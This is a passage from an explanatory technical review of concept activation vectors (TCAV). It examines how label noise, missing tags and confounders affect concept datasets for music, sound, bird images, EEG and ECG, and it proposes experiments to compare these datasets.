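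Here $h_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The network usually predicts different classes for concept examples and random examples, so the step pushes the two sets apart.

Soni and colleagues ranked test images from 20 ImageNet classes by how well they matched the CAV for "fins", and measured the share of great white and tiger shark images retrieved. With the new method, average recall in VGG16 over 50 random seeds rose from 18.35 to 76.83 per cent, and its standard deviation fell from 11.08 to 3.44 percentage points. The new method also averaged ten classifiers, which probably explains some of the extra stability.

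The rise does not establish that the CAV represents fins better. The test counted images of sharks without checking whether a fin was visible, so a CAV for "shark" would do very well on it. If the network classifies most of the fin pictures as sharks, the step makes their activations more typical of sharks in general, including the water and the body shape.

For TCAV, the method can create the effect it is supposed to measure. Suppose fins don't affect the shark logit, so the true sensitivity is zero. The step raises the positives' average shark logit by, say, 0.5 and leaves the negatives' average unchanged. In a layer where the logit is roughly linear, the difference of means then has a sensitivity of about +0.5 for every shark image, and the score for "fins" is 1. A fairer test would rank pictures of other animals with fins against pictures of sharks whose fins are hidden.

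### What no fitting method can repair

Using the difference of means prevents correlated noise from tilting the vector, but it does not reduce the contribution of any confounder, such as singing in the guitar example.

A classifier can partly discount such a confounder. When only some clips in each set contain singing, singing adds to the variation within the sets, so the classifier gives singing less weight. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the positives and 20 per cent of the negatives contain singing, and the sensitivity is −0.3 to guitar and +1 to singing. The table gives the result of linear discriminant analysis for this example with unlimited data, assuming that the guitar and singing directions are perpendicular and the remaining noise is equal in all directions.

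| Shift caused by singing, in standard deviations of the noise | Share of the singing direction in the classifier vector | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.13 | −0.17 |

The difference of means contains a share of 0.5 in all three cases and gives +0.2, which has the wrong sign. So a classifier vector can sometimes be better when there is a strong confounder and enough examples to learn how it varies. But the discount is incomplete, and the analyst can't tell from the vector how much singing remains.

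A difference of means takes almost no time to compute, so an analyst who uses a classifier can also calculate one. If the two vectors give sensitivities of opposite sign, correlated noise or a confounder may be the cause, and the examples are worth rechecking. Agreement is weaker evidence that the examples are sound, because both vectors may contain the same confounder.

The reduction disappears when singing occurs in every positive clip and in no negative one, because singing then does not vary within either set. No method that receives only the activations and the two labels can separate it from guitar in that case. Changing the method also does not make up for unsuitable negatives. For negatives, Schmalwasser and colleagues tried chest X-rays whose reports ruled out the concept, and all three of their fitting methods detected the concepts less accurately than with random X-rays. They suspect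 a sampling problem.

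## How are concept datasets built for music and other sound?

Concept datasets for sound usually start from tags, the short descriptions that listeners or annotators attach to recordings. People write tags to help others find a recording, so a missing tag is weak evidence that the sound is absent. Researchers have also used music composed for the purpose, streaming playlists, balanced collections of singers and, in 2026, clips from a music generator.

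### Why sound tags make difficult labels

A tagged sound may fill only part of the excerpt it labels. AudioSet, Google's collection of about two million ten-second excerpts from video soundtracks, gives each excerpt about two labels from a list of 527. Hershey, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification*, point out that the labelled sound often takes up only a small part of the excerpt. Their networks process 0.96 seconds at a time. If a bird calls for one second and the analyst cuts the excerpt into ten one-second pieces, all labelled "bird", nine of the ten positives contain no bird. They contain the wind and traffic of places where people record birds, so the CAV shifts towards outdoor noise.

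For part of AudioSet, Hershey and colleagues had annotators mark the start and end of each sound to within about a tenth of a second. An analyst can then take positives from the marked moments and negatives from other moments of the same recording. The team uses these "complementary negatives" to test classifiers. Such negatives would also be a good match for a CAV's positives, because both come from the same microphone and surroundings.

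Music tags usually describe a whole track, while researchers often have only a short preview. A genre tag probably holds for the preview too, but a guitar tag may not if the guitar enters only in the last chorus.

Missing tags are a bigger problem. Choi, Fazekas and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Noisy Labels on Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured them in the Million Song Dataset, whose tags come from users of the music site Last.fm. For each of four tags, they listened to 50 clips with the tag and 50 without it. The last two columns below apply the earlier formula for random label errors, where the factor is the share of the signal that remains.

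| Tag | Tagged clips where the tag is wrong | Untagged clips where it applies | Factor | Examples needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 6% | 12% | 0.82 | 1.5× |
| Female vocalists | 4% | 24% | 0.72 | 1.9× |
| Male vocalists | 2% | 64% | 0.34 | 8.7× |
| Guitar | 2% | 70% | 0.28 | 13× |

User tags are nearly always right, but untagged clips are poor negatives. Users had tagged only 1.4 per cent of the collection with "guitar", but 66.5 per cent of the clips in a separate random sample of 400 contained a guitar. Users had therefore tagged only about one guitar clip in fifty, so an untagged clip is almost as likely to contain a guitar as a clip drawn at random.

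Choi and colleagues suggest that listeners don't tag what they consider ordinary. For example, "bass guitar" is only the 238th most popular tag, although most popular music has a bass guitar. If so, the missing tags are systematic, and the factors in the table are optimistic because they were calculated for random errors.

Annotators can't add a missing label if nobody asks them about the concept. For each AudioSet excerpt, software proposed a few labels and annotators accepted or rejected between 2 and 15 of them, which left more than 500 other labels unchecked. Google also left the rejections out of the original release. It later had annotators mark every distinct sound in about 120,000 excerpts, but recorded no detail within musical segments because, as Hershey and colleagues explain, marking every instrument in an ensemble is extremely arduous. The verified absences released with the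 new labels also leave out instruments and genres, so an analyst can find 216 evaluation excerpts confirmed to be free of mosquitoes but none confirmed to be free of acoustic guitar.

AudioSet's positive labels vary in quality. Google's experts checked ten excerpts for most classes. All ten were correct for "acoustic guitar", according to Google's *Acoustic guitar* page, and eight were correct for "guitar", according to its *Guitar* page. *Weakly Labelled AudioSet Tagging with Attention Neural Networks* (2019) puts the share of correct labels for "harpsichord" at 40 per cent. Checks of ten excerpts give only rough estimates. At 95 per cent confidence, ten out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69 per cent, and eight out of ten with anything from 44 to 97 per cent.

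Published summaries of these checks disagree about how many AudioSet classes have a label error above 50 per cent. *FSD50K* (2020) gives about 18 per cent of classes, and *What is the ground truth?* (2021) gives 30 per cent. The two papers may have used estimates from different stages of the quality check, since Google re-rated many of the weaker classes and updated its estimates as it went. Both figures count only wrong labels because the checks ignore missing ones, which *PSLA* (2021) stresses are also common.

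Some of the wrong labels follow a pattern, which the earlier formulas showed is more harmful than random error. Google's *Announcing AudioSet* (2017) reports that annotators took "roll", meant for a hard object rolling along, for drum rolls, and "dribble", meant for an uneven flow of water, for basketball. A CAV trained on those "roll" labels would have represented drums instead of rolling objects. User tags can be worse. *Learning Sound Event Classifiers from Web Audio with Noisy Labels* (2019) found noise in about 60 per cent of labels taken from tags on a sound-sharing site. In 38 per cent, the label was wrong and the true sound was not on the list of classes.

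The FSD50K collection of about 51,000 sound clips is a better source of negatives. When its annotators re-examined 11,847 clips, they found that 94.3 per cent of the existing labels were correct, but 50.9 per cent of the clips lacked at least one label. They added the missing labels, and 10,231 of these clips went into the evaluation set. In that set, a clip without a label for a sound does not contain that sound, apart from human error. Labels in the rest of the collection may still be missing, and a few large uploaders supply much of its material for some instruments, such as the trumpet, so those clips are less useful than their number suggests.

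Overlapping tags also put positives among the negatives. In the Million Song Dataset, only 30 per cent of the tracks tagged "female vocalist" also have the tag "female vocalists", and only 39 per cent of the "indie rock" tracks also have the tag "rock". Negatives for "rock" drawn from tracks without that tag may therefore include a good deal of indie rock. Merging synonyms and adding parent genres before drawing the negatives is an easy way to remove this error.

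Even if the tags were complete and correct, the attributes would still be correlated, because musicians choose instruments, genre and tempo together. Acoustic guitars are common in folk and country and rare in techno, so if one set has acoustic guitar and the other doesn't, the two will usually also differ in genre, and often in tempo and drums.

### Commissioned music, playlists and balanced singers

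Three teams did not rely on a single tag to build their concept datasets. In *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022) had musical experts define the concepts. In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) treated each playlist on the streaming service Deezer as a concept. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) used a collection with details about singers and balanced it by genre.

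| | Expert-chosen patterns | Playlists | Balanced singer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Alberti bass, difficult music, contrapuntal texture | 3,635 playlists, including genres, instruments and moods | Male or female singer, seven languages |
| Positives | 30 excerpts per concept | The playlist's tracks, 75 on average | Up to 50 tracks per genre |
| Negatives | Ten sets of random piano excerpts | Tracks outside the playlist | As many tracks without the attribute, from the same genre |
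| Accuracy of the concept classifier | Above 90% | 83.8% on average | Above 80% for "female" in three of four networks |
| Use of the CAVs | TCAV scores for composers | A hierarchy of related concepts | Share of each genre's tracks on the concept's side |

Foscarin and colleagues used expert-chosen musical patterns to study a network that identifies the composer of a piano piece from 13 candidates with 93 per cent accuracy. Its input is a piano roll, a grid that records which of the 88 keys sound at each moment. For Alberti bass, an accompaniment in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another, a semi-professional pianist composed 30 excerpts, varying the key, tempo and right hand as much as possible. For difficult music, the team relied on a publisher's difficulty ranking and sampled from several composers. For contrapuntal texture, in which several melodies run independently,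 the team used performances of Bach fugues that the network had not seen in training.

The results mostly match what a musicologist would expect. Alberti bass counts towards Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven and against Chopin, Liszt and Debussy. Difficulty counts towards Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin and Rachmaninoff and against Bach, Haydn and Mozart. The team was surprised that Alberti bass also counts towards Bach and Brahms. They suspect that harmony is a confounder, since it is fairly simple in all the Alberti excerpts.

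The source of the excerpts is another possible confounder. One pianist wrote all the Alberti excerpts for the study, while the negatives come from MAESTRO, a collection of recorded piano performances. A classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly may be detecting that pianist's habits as well as the Alberti pattern. The same concern arises with recorded sound. *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction With Pre-Trained Audio Embeddings* (2023) found that three audio networks recognised instruments about equally well within one collection but differed in how well they carried over to another.

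Every positive example in the fugue set is by Bach, so the CAV can encode any trait of Bach's music, and the finding that contrapuntal texture counts towards Bach was almost guaranteed. The positive result for Mozart is more informative because none of his music was in the positive set. Fugues by other composers would have made a better test.

The choice of layer also affects what the results mean. The team reports scores for the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. If only averaging and a linear step follow that layer, as is usual in this design, each CAV must score exactly 0 or 1 for a composer. The reported significance then means that at least nine of the ten runs gave the same score, and the scores don't show how many of a composer's pieces respond to the concept.

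Playlists can serve as concept datasets with hardly any labelling, since curators have already gathered the examples. Afchar and colleagues took 1,498 playlists from Deezer's editors and 2,137 from its users, with a 30-second preview of each track. They passed the previews through MusiCNN, a network trained on the Million Song Dataset, and fitted a logistic regression for each playlist. They discarded 192 playlists whose classifiers were less than 70 per cent accurate on held-out tracks.

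Many of the discarded playlists had themes that can't be heard in the music, such as film soundtracks, charts and new releases. Others failed because the network could not distinguish Japanese jazz from British jazz. The filter removes concepts that the layer doesn't represent, but it can't remove playlists that are easy to recognise for the wrong reason. The "City sounds" playlists, each named after a city, passed the filter, but their CAVs were close to 1960s music because of the curator's taste. High accuracy shows that a playlist's tracks have something in common, which the title may describe badly.

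The accuracy measured for a single playlist is also uncertain. A fifth of 75 tracks is 15, so if the test used as many negatives, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 8 points. Some playlists near the threshold will have passed or failed by chance. The negatives are unverified, which matters most for broad themes such as "pop".

Afchar and colleagues linked concepts whose playlists fall on the positive side of one another's classifiers, and built a tree from the links. They did not compute TCAV scores. On a smaller collection with expert categories, only 49 per cent of the links between genres stayed within one category, though they argue that some of the expert categories are not musical. The Deezer tree plausibly places "Surf" and "Stoner Rock" under "LSD Trip", but it also places "Rock Christmas" there, which is less plausible. Playlists are therefore suited to a first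 survey of many concepts, and researchers should listen to the tracks before drawing a conclusion about any one concept.

Gebhardt and colleagues tested whether music networks associate genres with the singer's gender or language. They started from STraDa, a dataset of singer traits cross-checked against several sources, and obtained 22,168 previews. Some combinations of genre and gender were rare, so they added 251 tracks from playlists and labelled these by ear. For each concept, they drew equal numbers of positives and negatives within every genre, which removes genre as a confounder. Gender and language were the only other attributes they could control, and they acknowledge that jazz sung by women may still differ from jazz sung by men in arrangement, for example.

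They tested four networks: MERT and MuQ, which were trained on music; MuQ-MuLan, which was also trained on text about music; and Whisper, a speech recogniser. For each concept they trained 500 CAVs, each on a quarter of the data. These networks have no genre output, and so no genre logit to differentiate, so the "TCAV score" here is the share of a genre's tracks that fall on the concept's side of the classifier's boundary. This score does not measure whether any prediction uses the concept.

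In MERT, scores for "female vocals" were well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop, and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul. Classical music had MERT's second-lowest score but scored above 0.5 in the other three networks. All four used the same example sets, so the examples alone can't explain this reversal. MuQ-MuLan had the most extreme scores, which the team attributes to cultural associations in its training text.

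A little arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose half of a genre's test tracks have the concept. Let $m$ be the share of those that the classifier misses, and $f$ the share of the other half that it wrongly accepts. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{(1-m) + f}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{f-m}{2}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{m+f}{2}$$

The score's distance from 0.5 therefore can't exceed the classifier's error rate in that genre. If a classifier misses 60 per cent of the women who sing metal and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the men, the score is 0.25, which is 0.25 away from 0.5, and the error rate is 0.35. A perfect classifier scores exactly 0.5 for every genre, however strongly the network associates the genre with men.

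Whisper's classifier for Portuguese was almost perfect, so its scores had to be close to 0.5 for most genres. The scores would look much the same whether or not Whisper keeps language separate from genre, so they are little evidence for Gebhardt and colleagues' interpretation that it does, though that interpretation may be correct. MuQ-MuLan's "female" classifier was the least accurate of the four, which left the most room for extreme scores. Comparing the average distance from the classifier's boundary for women and men within each genre would avoid this limit on the scores.

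The CAVs also exposed label errors, even though the collection had been cross-checked. The team adjusted a "hip-hop" vector to reduce its preference for male singers, then listened to the tracks labelled male that still ranked high. Many of them featured women. A CAV learned from mostly correct labels was therefore good enough to find some of the wrong ones.

### ConceptCaps: generating the examples

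These approaches are all limited to existing music. For *ConceptCaps*, Sienkiewicz, Neumann and Modrzejewski (2026) instead generated new clips from lists of attributes, so every clip has a label for each attribute. They designed the dataset, which appeared in January 2026, specifically for methods such as TCAV.

The starting point was MusicCaps, a set of 5,521 music clips with descriptions and tags written by people. The tags are free text and vary widely. In the rows on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, one song has the tags "ukulele accompaniment" and "medium tempo", but also "message of kindness" and "private music video", which nobody could verify from the sound. A recording of a shofar, a ram's-horn trumpet, has the tag "no voices", which is the kind of explicit label of absence that a concept dataset needs.

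The team grouped the tags into categories such as instruments, genres, moods and tempo. It kept clips with a clear description and coherent tags from at least three categories, which left 1,890 clips and 200 attributes.

**Sampling attributes.** Picking attributes at random would produce contradictions such as "quiet death metal". The team therefore trained a variational autoencoder on the 1,890 attribute lists. This kind of network compresses each list $x$, here a row of zeros and ones, into a short code $z$ of 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list from the code. Training minimises

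$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the distribution of codes for a list, $q(z \mid x)$, is from a standard normal distribution, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. After training, the analyst can draw a random code from the standard normal distribution and decode it into a new attribute list. The analyst can also fix some attributes and use the autoencoder to fill in the rest.

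The team chose $\beta = 0.25$ because the autoencoder produced only a few common combinations at higher values. At 0.25, it got an average of 0.5 per cent of the attributes wrong when reconstructing a list. Of 1,000 newly sampled lists, 96 per cent were distinct.

Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, turned each list into a caption of about 31 words. The team had fine-tuned the model on the 1,890 human captions, because without fine-tuning it often added invented details or padding.

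MusicGen, also from Meta, generated a 30-second music clip from each caption, for a total of 21,433 clips, or 178 hours. Meta trained MusicGen only on music it owned or had licensed, and MusicGen's terms restrict the clips to non-commercial research.

The team checked how well the captions matched the audio using CLAP, a network that maps text and sound into one shared space. The mean similarity was 0.5563, higher than for LP-MusicCaps, a much larger set with machine-written captions. MusicCaps had many well-matched clips, but also many more with a similarity near zero. Captions from the fine-tuned model gave better matches than captions from the unadapted one. The team also computed the Fréchet audio distance, which compares the overall distribution of the generated clips with that of real music, and got 0.5135. Lower is better, but 0.5135 is hard to judge without the same figure for another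 dataset.

The last test used TCAV. The team trained an image-style network on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 clips in ten genres, and the network reached 80 per cent accuracy. With concept sets from ConceptCaps, "slow tempo" scored about 0.8 for classical music and low for metal. "Acoustic guitar" scored about 0.9 for country. "Electric guitar" was important for rock and metal but not for classical music. Sienkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the dataset is effective for concept-based interpretability.

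### How much cleaner are the generated sets?

ConceptCaps solves some of the problems with tags. Every clip has a yes-or-no label for each of the 200 attributes, so no label is missing because a listener didn't add a tag. MusicGen produces both the positives and the negatives, so a classifier can't separate them by source. Analysts can also generate more examples of a rare attribute.

But the labels record what the team requested, and nobody has systematically listened to the clips to check what MusicGen produced. Each request passes through Llama and then MusicGen, and either model can omit or add something. No error rates have been measured, so the percentages in this example are invented. If Llama mentions 95 per cent of the attributes on a list and MusicGen includes 80 per cent of the instruments in a caption, 24 per cent of the clips labelled "acoustic guitar" would have none. If MusicGen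 also adds an acoustic guitar to 20 per cent of the clips without that label, the factor would be 1 − 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.56, which is worse than the factor for "female vocalists" in the Million Song Dataset.

Such errors are unlikely to be random. A generator is more likely to include a requested acoustic guitar in a folk song than in a techno track, and may well add one to a folk song without being prompted to. Guitar and folk could then be more strongly correlated in the audio than in the labels, so balancing the labels by genre would still leave the audio unbalanced.

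The CLAP score can't rule this out, because it compares a whole caption with a whole clip. A clip that matches on genre, mood and tempo can score well without the requested guitar. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in shared text-audio spaces, including CLAP's. The features that best matched a concept's wording were often not the ones active in music that expressed it, and classifiers that used only the features matched to the wording detected the concept hardly better than chance. A good overall match between text and audio is therefore weak evidence that a clip has any one attribute.

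The ConceptCaps paper reports that MusicGen received no lyrics and that the audio does not represent the vocal attributes, although the labels still include them. If no clip contains a voice, the expected difference between the means of the clips with and without a vocal label reflects only confounders. For example, if 60 per cent of the clips labelled "female vocals" are pop, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the CAV contains 0.4 times the pop direction and no voice component. It could still separate the two sets well, score high for the class "pop" and pass the significance test. The vocal concepts in ConceptCaps are therefore best left out of CAV analyses.

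Co-occurrence affects the other concepts too. The autoencoder is designed to reproduce which attributes occur together, and its co-occurrence patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with those in MusicCaps. This makes the clips more realistic, but it also carries confounders into the new dataset, which is a problem for TCAV. Some of these confounders may exist only by chance. If only 20 of the 1,890 clips have some instrument, the share of those clips that are slow can easily be 10 points too high by chance. An autoencoder that learns this link will reproduce it in every later sample, so generating more clips would not remove it.

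The existing pipeline could avoid this. Its autoencoder accepts fixed attributes, so an analyst could request "acoustic guitar" equally often in every genre and at every tempo. MusicGen might render the odder combinations badly, so the audio would need checking.

The TCAV test does not show whether the sets are clean, because its results are compared only with musical expectations. A score of 0.9 for acoustic guitar and country is equally consistent with a CAV that encodes acoustic guitars and one that encodes folk-like music in general, which also resembles country. An instrument's confounders tend to be associated with the same genres as the instrument itself, so even a confounded CAV can easily produce the expected result.

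Sienkiewicz and colleagues also don't report how many examples each concept had, how many CAVs they trained or whether the scores passed a significance test. Most importantly, they didn't compute scores with CAVs trained on raw MusicCaps tags or any other noisy source, and the noisy tags might also have given 0.9 for country.

### An experiment that would settle the benefit

The missing comparison needs one network, one layer and several concept datasets for the same concept, with equally many examples in each. For acoustic guitar, the sets could be built up in steps, so that each differs from the one before in a single respect where possible:

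| Set | Positives and negatives | What a change from the previous set would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MusicCaps clips with and without the tag | (starting point) |
| 2 | The same, from the 1,890 filtered clips | The benefit of filtering |
| 3 | ConceptCaps clips with and without the requested attribute | The combined effect of generated audio and requested labels |
| 4 | ConceptCaps clips, sorted again by listeners | The cost of requests that MusicGen did not follow |
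| 5 | As set 4, balanced by genre, tempo and other instruments | The cost of co-occurrence |

TCAV scores also need to be checked against something other than the experimenter's expectations. Multitrack recordings, which store each instrument separately, can make this possible. For every song with an acoustic guitar, the experimenter turns the guitar down slightly, keeps the overall loudness constant and records whether the "country" logit falls. The share of songs in which it falls directly measures how often the guitar supports the class. TCAV should give roughly the same number for the same songs, and the better concept dataset is the one whose score is closer to that share. Turning the guitar down slightly is better than removing it, because TCAV also measures the effect of a small step and a song without its main instrument may be unlike anything in the training data.

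Besides country and acoustic guitar, the experiment should test concepts for which the direct measurement contradicts expectation, such as an instrument that is common in a genre but that the network ignores. These concepts are informative because a confounded CAV will give such an instrument a high score, while a clean one should not. The experiment should also include "female vocals" as a control. The ConceptCaps audio lacks voices, so any consistent effect from that set must come from something other than voices.

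Repeating the comparison with 50, 200 and 800 examples per set would separate the two kinds of error. If ConceptCaps is closer to the direct measurement at 50 examples but has no advantage at 800, its benefit is a stronger signal, which a larger set with ordinary tags could also provide. If it is still closer at 800, it has removed a systematic error. If all the sets converge on the same wrong score, they share a confounder that the generation process has copied.

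Deliberately corrupting labels would help measure the benefit of the whole procedure. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2020), in *The Impact of Label Noise on a Music Tagger*, corrupted carefully checked labels to work out how much a music tagger had learned from naturally noisy ones. An experimenter could similarly mislabel a growing share of the clips in set 5 until its scores are as inaccurate as those from set 1. If that takes 30 per cent wrong labels, the whole procedure improves accuracy as much as correcting 30 per cent of the labels would.

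If a network generates music, the analyst can also check a CAV by adding it to the activations and listening to the result. *Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* did this with vectors from linear classifiers and used an independent audio-language model to evaluate the output. In this evaluation, subtracting a vector suppressed its concept, but adding one worked only in some settings, and adding too much degraded the music. The same test on CAVs from sets 1 to 5 would show whether a vector labelled "acoustic guitar" adds a guitar or turns the whole piece into folk.

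## How are concept datasets built for images, medical signals and text?

Analysts build concept datasets for images, medical signals and text in three main ways. They reuse labels made for another purpose, derive concepts from clinical records, or edit examples so that only the concept changes.

| Method | Error it controls | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for each image | Missing tags, if annotators answer the same questions for every image | Single annotators' mistakes, and whatever usually accompanies the concept |
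| One label per species, by majority vote | Single annotators' mistakes | Variation within the species, and every other trait of the species |
| Clinical records from one diagnosis only | The diagnosis as a confounder | Differences between patients and recordings |
| Edited pairs | Everything the edit leaves unchanged | Whatever else the edit changes |

### Broden's textures

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced Broden, which merges five image collections. Annotators outlined most objects and parts pixel by pixel, while texture and scene labels apply to whole images. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), software also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names, and Broden includes only the 1,197 labels that have at least ten examples.

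All 47 textures in Broden, including "striped", come from the Describable Textures Dataset, which *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced. The dataset contains 5,640 pictures from the web, each labelled with one or more adjectives from a fixed list. Broden has about 140 pictures per texture on average, more than it has for most concepts. The texture fills the picture, so a CAV for "striped" is unlikely to depend on where the stripes are.

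The dataset does not control what each texture appears on. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) dropped the categories "freckled" and "potholed" because their pictures mainly show human faces and roads. A "freckled" CAV trained with random negatives would therefore encode faces as well as freckles. Faces without freckles would be better negatives.

The source of the images is also a confounder when the negatives for a texture come from elsewhere in Broden, because the positives and negatives then come from different collections. Using the other 46 textures as negatives avoids this but produces a relative CAV. These negatives also need checking, because annotators chose only from the list of adjectives. A picture without the label "person" may still show a person.

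### Bird attributes and annotator confidence

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 28 questions about each bird, covering 312 attributes such as 15 possible belly colours. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but only one answered the attribute questions for each bird. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than species names.

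The workers also rated their certainty as 1 (part not visible), 2 (guessing), 3 (probably) or 4 (definitely). An analyst can use these ratings to drop guesses and hidden parts, but should apply the same threshold to positives and negatives. If only the positives for "red belly" must have a visible belly, the CAV will also encode a camera angle that shows the belly.

Most concept bottleneck research uses a simplified version of these labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) explains that one worker may call a belly red and another may call it rufous, a reddish brown. The paper therefore gave every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote within that species. It kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species have after the vote.

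Voting removes many individual mistakes but introduces systematic ones. If most birds of a species have black wings, a brown-winged female gets the label "black wings", and so does a bird whose wings are out of sight. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the original answers for each photograph. They agreed for only about 82 per cent of image–attribute pairs. Agreement was about 84 per cent among answers marked "definitely", so doubtful answers explain little of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen the attribute but the species label said it was absent.

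Suppose the workers were right and the species labels mark roughly a quarter of all pairs as present. About 26 per cent of the positives and 15 per cent of the negatives would then be wrong. The formula for random errors would give a factor of 0.59, so a CAV would need nearly three times as many examples. This estimate is optimistic because the errors are not random but vary with sex, plumage and pose.

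Labelling attributes by species also rules out the best remedy for confounding. Schnoor and colleagues' species-balanced direction compares birds with and without an attribute within each species, which is impossible when every photograph of a species has the same label. The positives for "red belly" are all the photographs of certain species, so the CAV can encode anything else those species share.

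Saralajew and colleagues found signs of this in a network that computes each concept score from a small patch of the photograph. They checked how often the highest-scoring patch lay close to the body part that the concept describes:

| Body part | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

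With species labels, the network often predicted the labels for the body, wings and tail from the head, which helps identify the species. A CAV is computed from an already trained network, so the figures don't apply directly, but its classifier can learn the same shortcut. The original answers, filtered by a confidence threshold, are a better source for CAVs despite their noise.

### Brain recordings: labelled events and computed anatomy

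An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to a network pretrained on unlabelled EEGs. They trained one copy to detect seizures in 60-second windows and another to tell left from right fist movements in 4-second windows. Balanced accuracy was 0.73 for seizures and 0.83 for fist movements, where chance is 0.5. Each concept had at most 40 examples, and they used 50 random sets.

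Some concepts came from events that annotators had marked in the recordings, such as epileptic discharges and eye movements. Two kinds of periodic epileptic discharge had high scores for "seizure" in nearly all of the five layers tested, as a doctor would expect.

Event labels record when something happened, but they don't make the patients in the positive and negative sets comparable. Patients with such discharges may also differ from those in the negative set in diagnosis or medication, and the CAV can encode those differences. Taking negatives from the same patients, at moments without a discharge, would remove confounders that stay constant within a patient.

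The fist-movement concepts have a different problem, because their positive examples come from one collection and their negatives from Temple University Hospital. The left-fist concept still had a positive influence on the class "left fist", while the right-fist concept had a negative one. The difference in source alone can't explain these opposite signs, because it is the same for both concepts.

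Other concepts combined a brain area with a frequency band, such as alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles per second) in the right motor cortex. Nobody labels these by hand, so Madsen and colleagues computed them from 200 recordings of people at rest:

1. Cut each recording into 4-second windows and filter out all but one frequency band.
2. Estimate the power in 23 areas of each half of the brain from the scalp signals.
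3. For each area, subtract the average power over the session and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Label the window with the area that deviates most, upwards or downwards.

This method produces many examples without annotators, and both the positives and the negatives come from the hospital's recordings. The errors now come from the calculation, because many patterns of brain activity can produce the same scalp signals.

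The last step can also mix positive windows where alpha power in the right motor cortex is unusually high with others where it is unusually low. If the two kinds were equally common and their deviations equally large, most of the signal would cancel.

For "left fist", the right motor cortex scored positive in all five layers, while the left scored negative or had no significant effect. The primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side. This is reasonable evidence that the network distinguishes the two sides of the brain, but the positive score is harder to interpret. The right motor cortex controls the left hand, and alpha power falls in an area that becomes active, so a CAV for high alpha power there should score negative. Separate concepts for high and low power would show what the positive score means.

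### Heart recordings: a control and four retrained networks

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) studied a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The data were 84 recordings, each about a day long, cut into 10-second windows. The network reached an AUC of 0.976 on patients it had not been trained on.

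The team took three concepts from the beat and rhythm labels that came with the recordings: irregular timing between beats, the share of abnormal (ectopic) beats, and the time to the nearest change of rhythm. For each concept and each of three layers, they learned 200 CAVs from up to 300 positive and 300 comparison windows, and compared the scores with those of random CAVs.

Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing could encode the diagnosis instead. The team therefore rebuilt every CAV from windows without fibrillation, so that the diagnosis was the same in the concept and negative sets. They also trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points and repeated the controlled test on each. In the table, + means a significant positive effect, − a significant negative effect and "n.s." no significant effect.

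| Concept | Layer | Original network, all windows | Original network, no fibrillation | All five networks, no fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 + |
| | Middle | − | − | 2 +, 2 −, 1 n.s. |
| | Final | − | + | 3 +, 2 n.s. |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | 5 + |
| | Middle | − | − | 3 +, 2 − |
| | Final | n.s. | + | 4 +, 1 n.s. |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 +, 3 − |
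| | Middle | + | n.s. | 4 −, 1 n.s. |
| | Final | − | − | 2 +, 2 −, 1 n.s. |

Six of the nine results survived the control with the same sign. Only two of those six had the same sign in all five networks. Jennah and colleagues count three replications, but their rule requires a result to be significant in the original network, and the third, distance to rhythm change in the middle layer, was not. Only the early-layer results for irregular timing and ectopic beats qualify.

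Those two may be a single finding. An ectopic beat comes early and disrupts the timing, so many of the irregular windows without fibrillation probably contain ectopic beats. Balancing each concept within levels of the other would help separate them.

The significance tests are weak evidence because all 200 runs use the same recordings, which come from fewer than 84 patients. The control also does not remove differences between patients. For example, windows close to a rhythm change can come only from patients whose rhythm changes.

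The reversals are more informative because the recordings stayed the same and only the network changed. They show that one trained network is not enough to support a claim about how this kind of network detects fibrillation. The original scores may still be right, since networks with different starting points may really use a concept differently. The study used one architecture, one collection and five networks, which is too little to estimate how common such reversals are.

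### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

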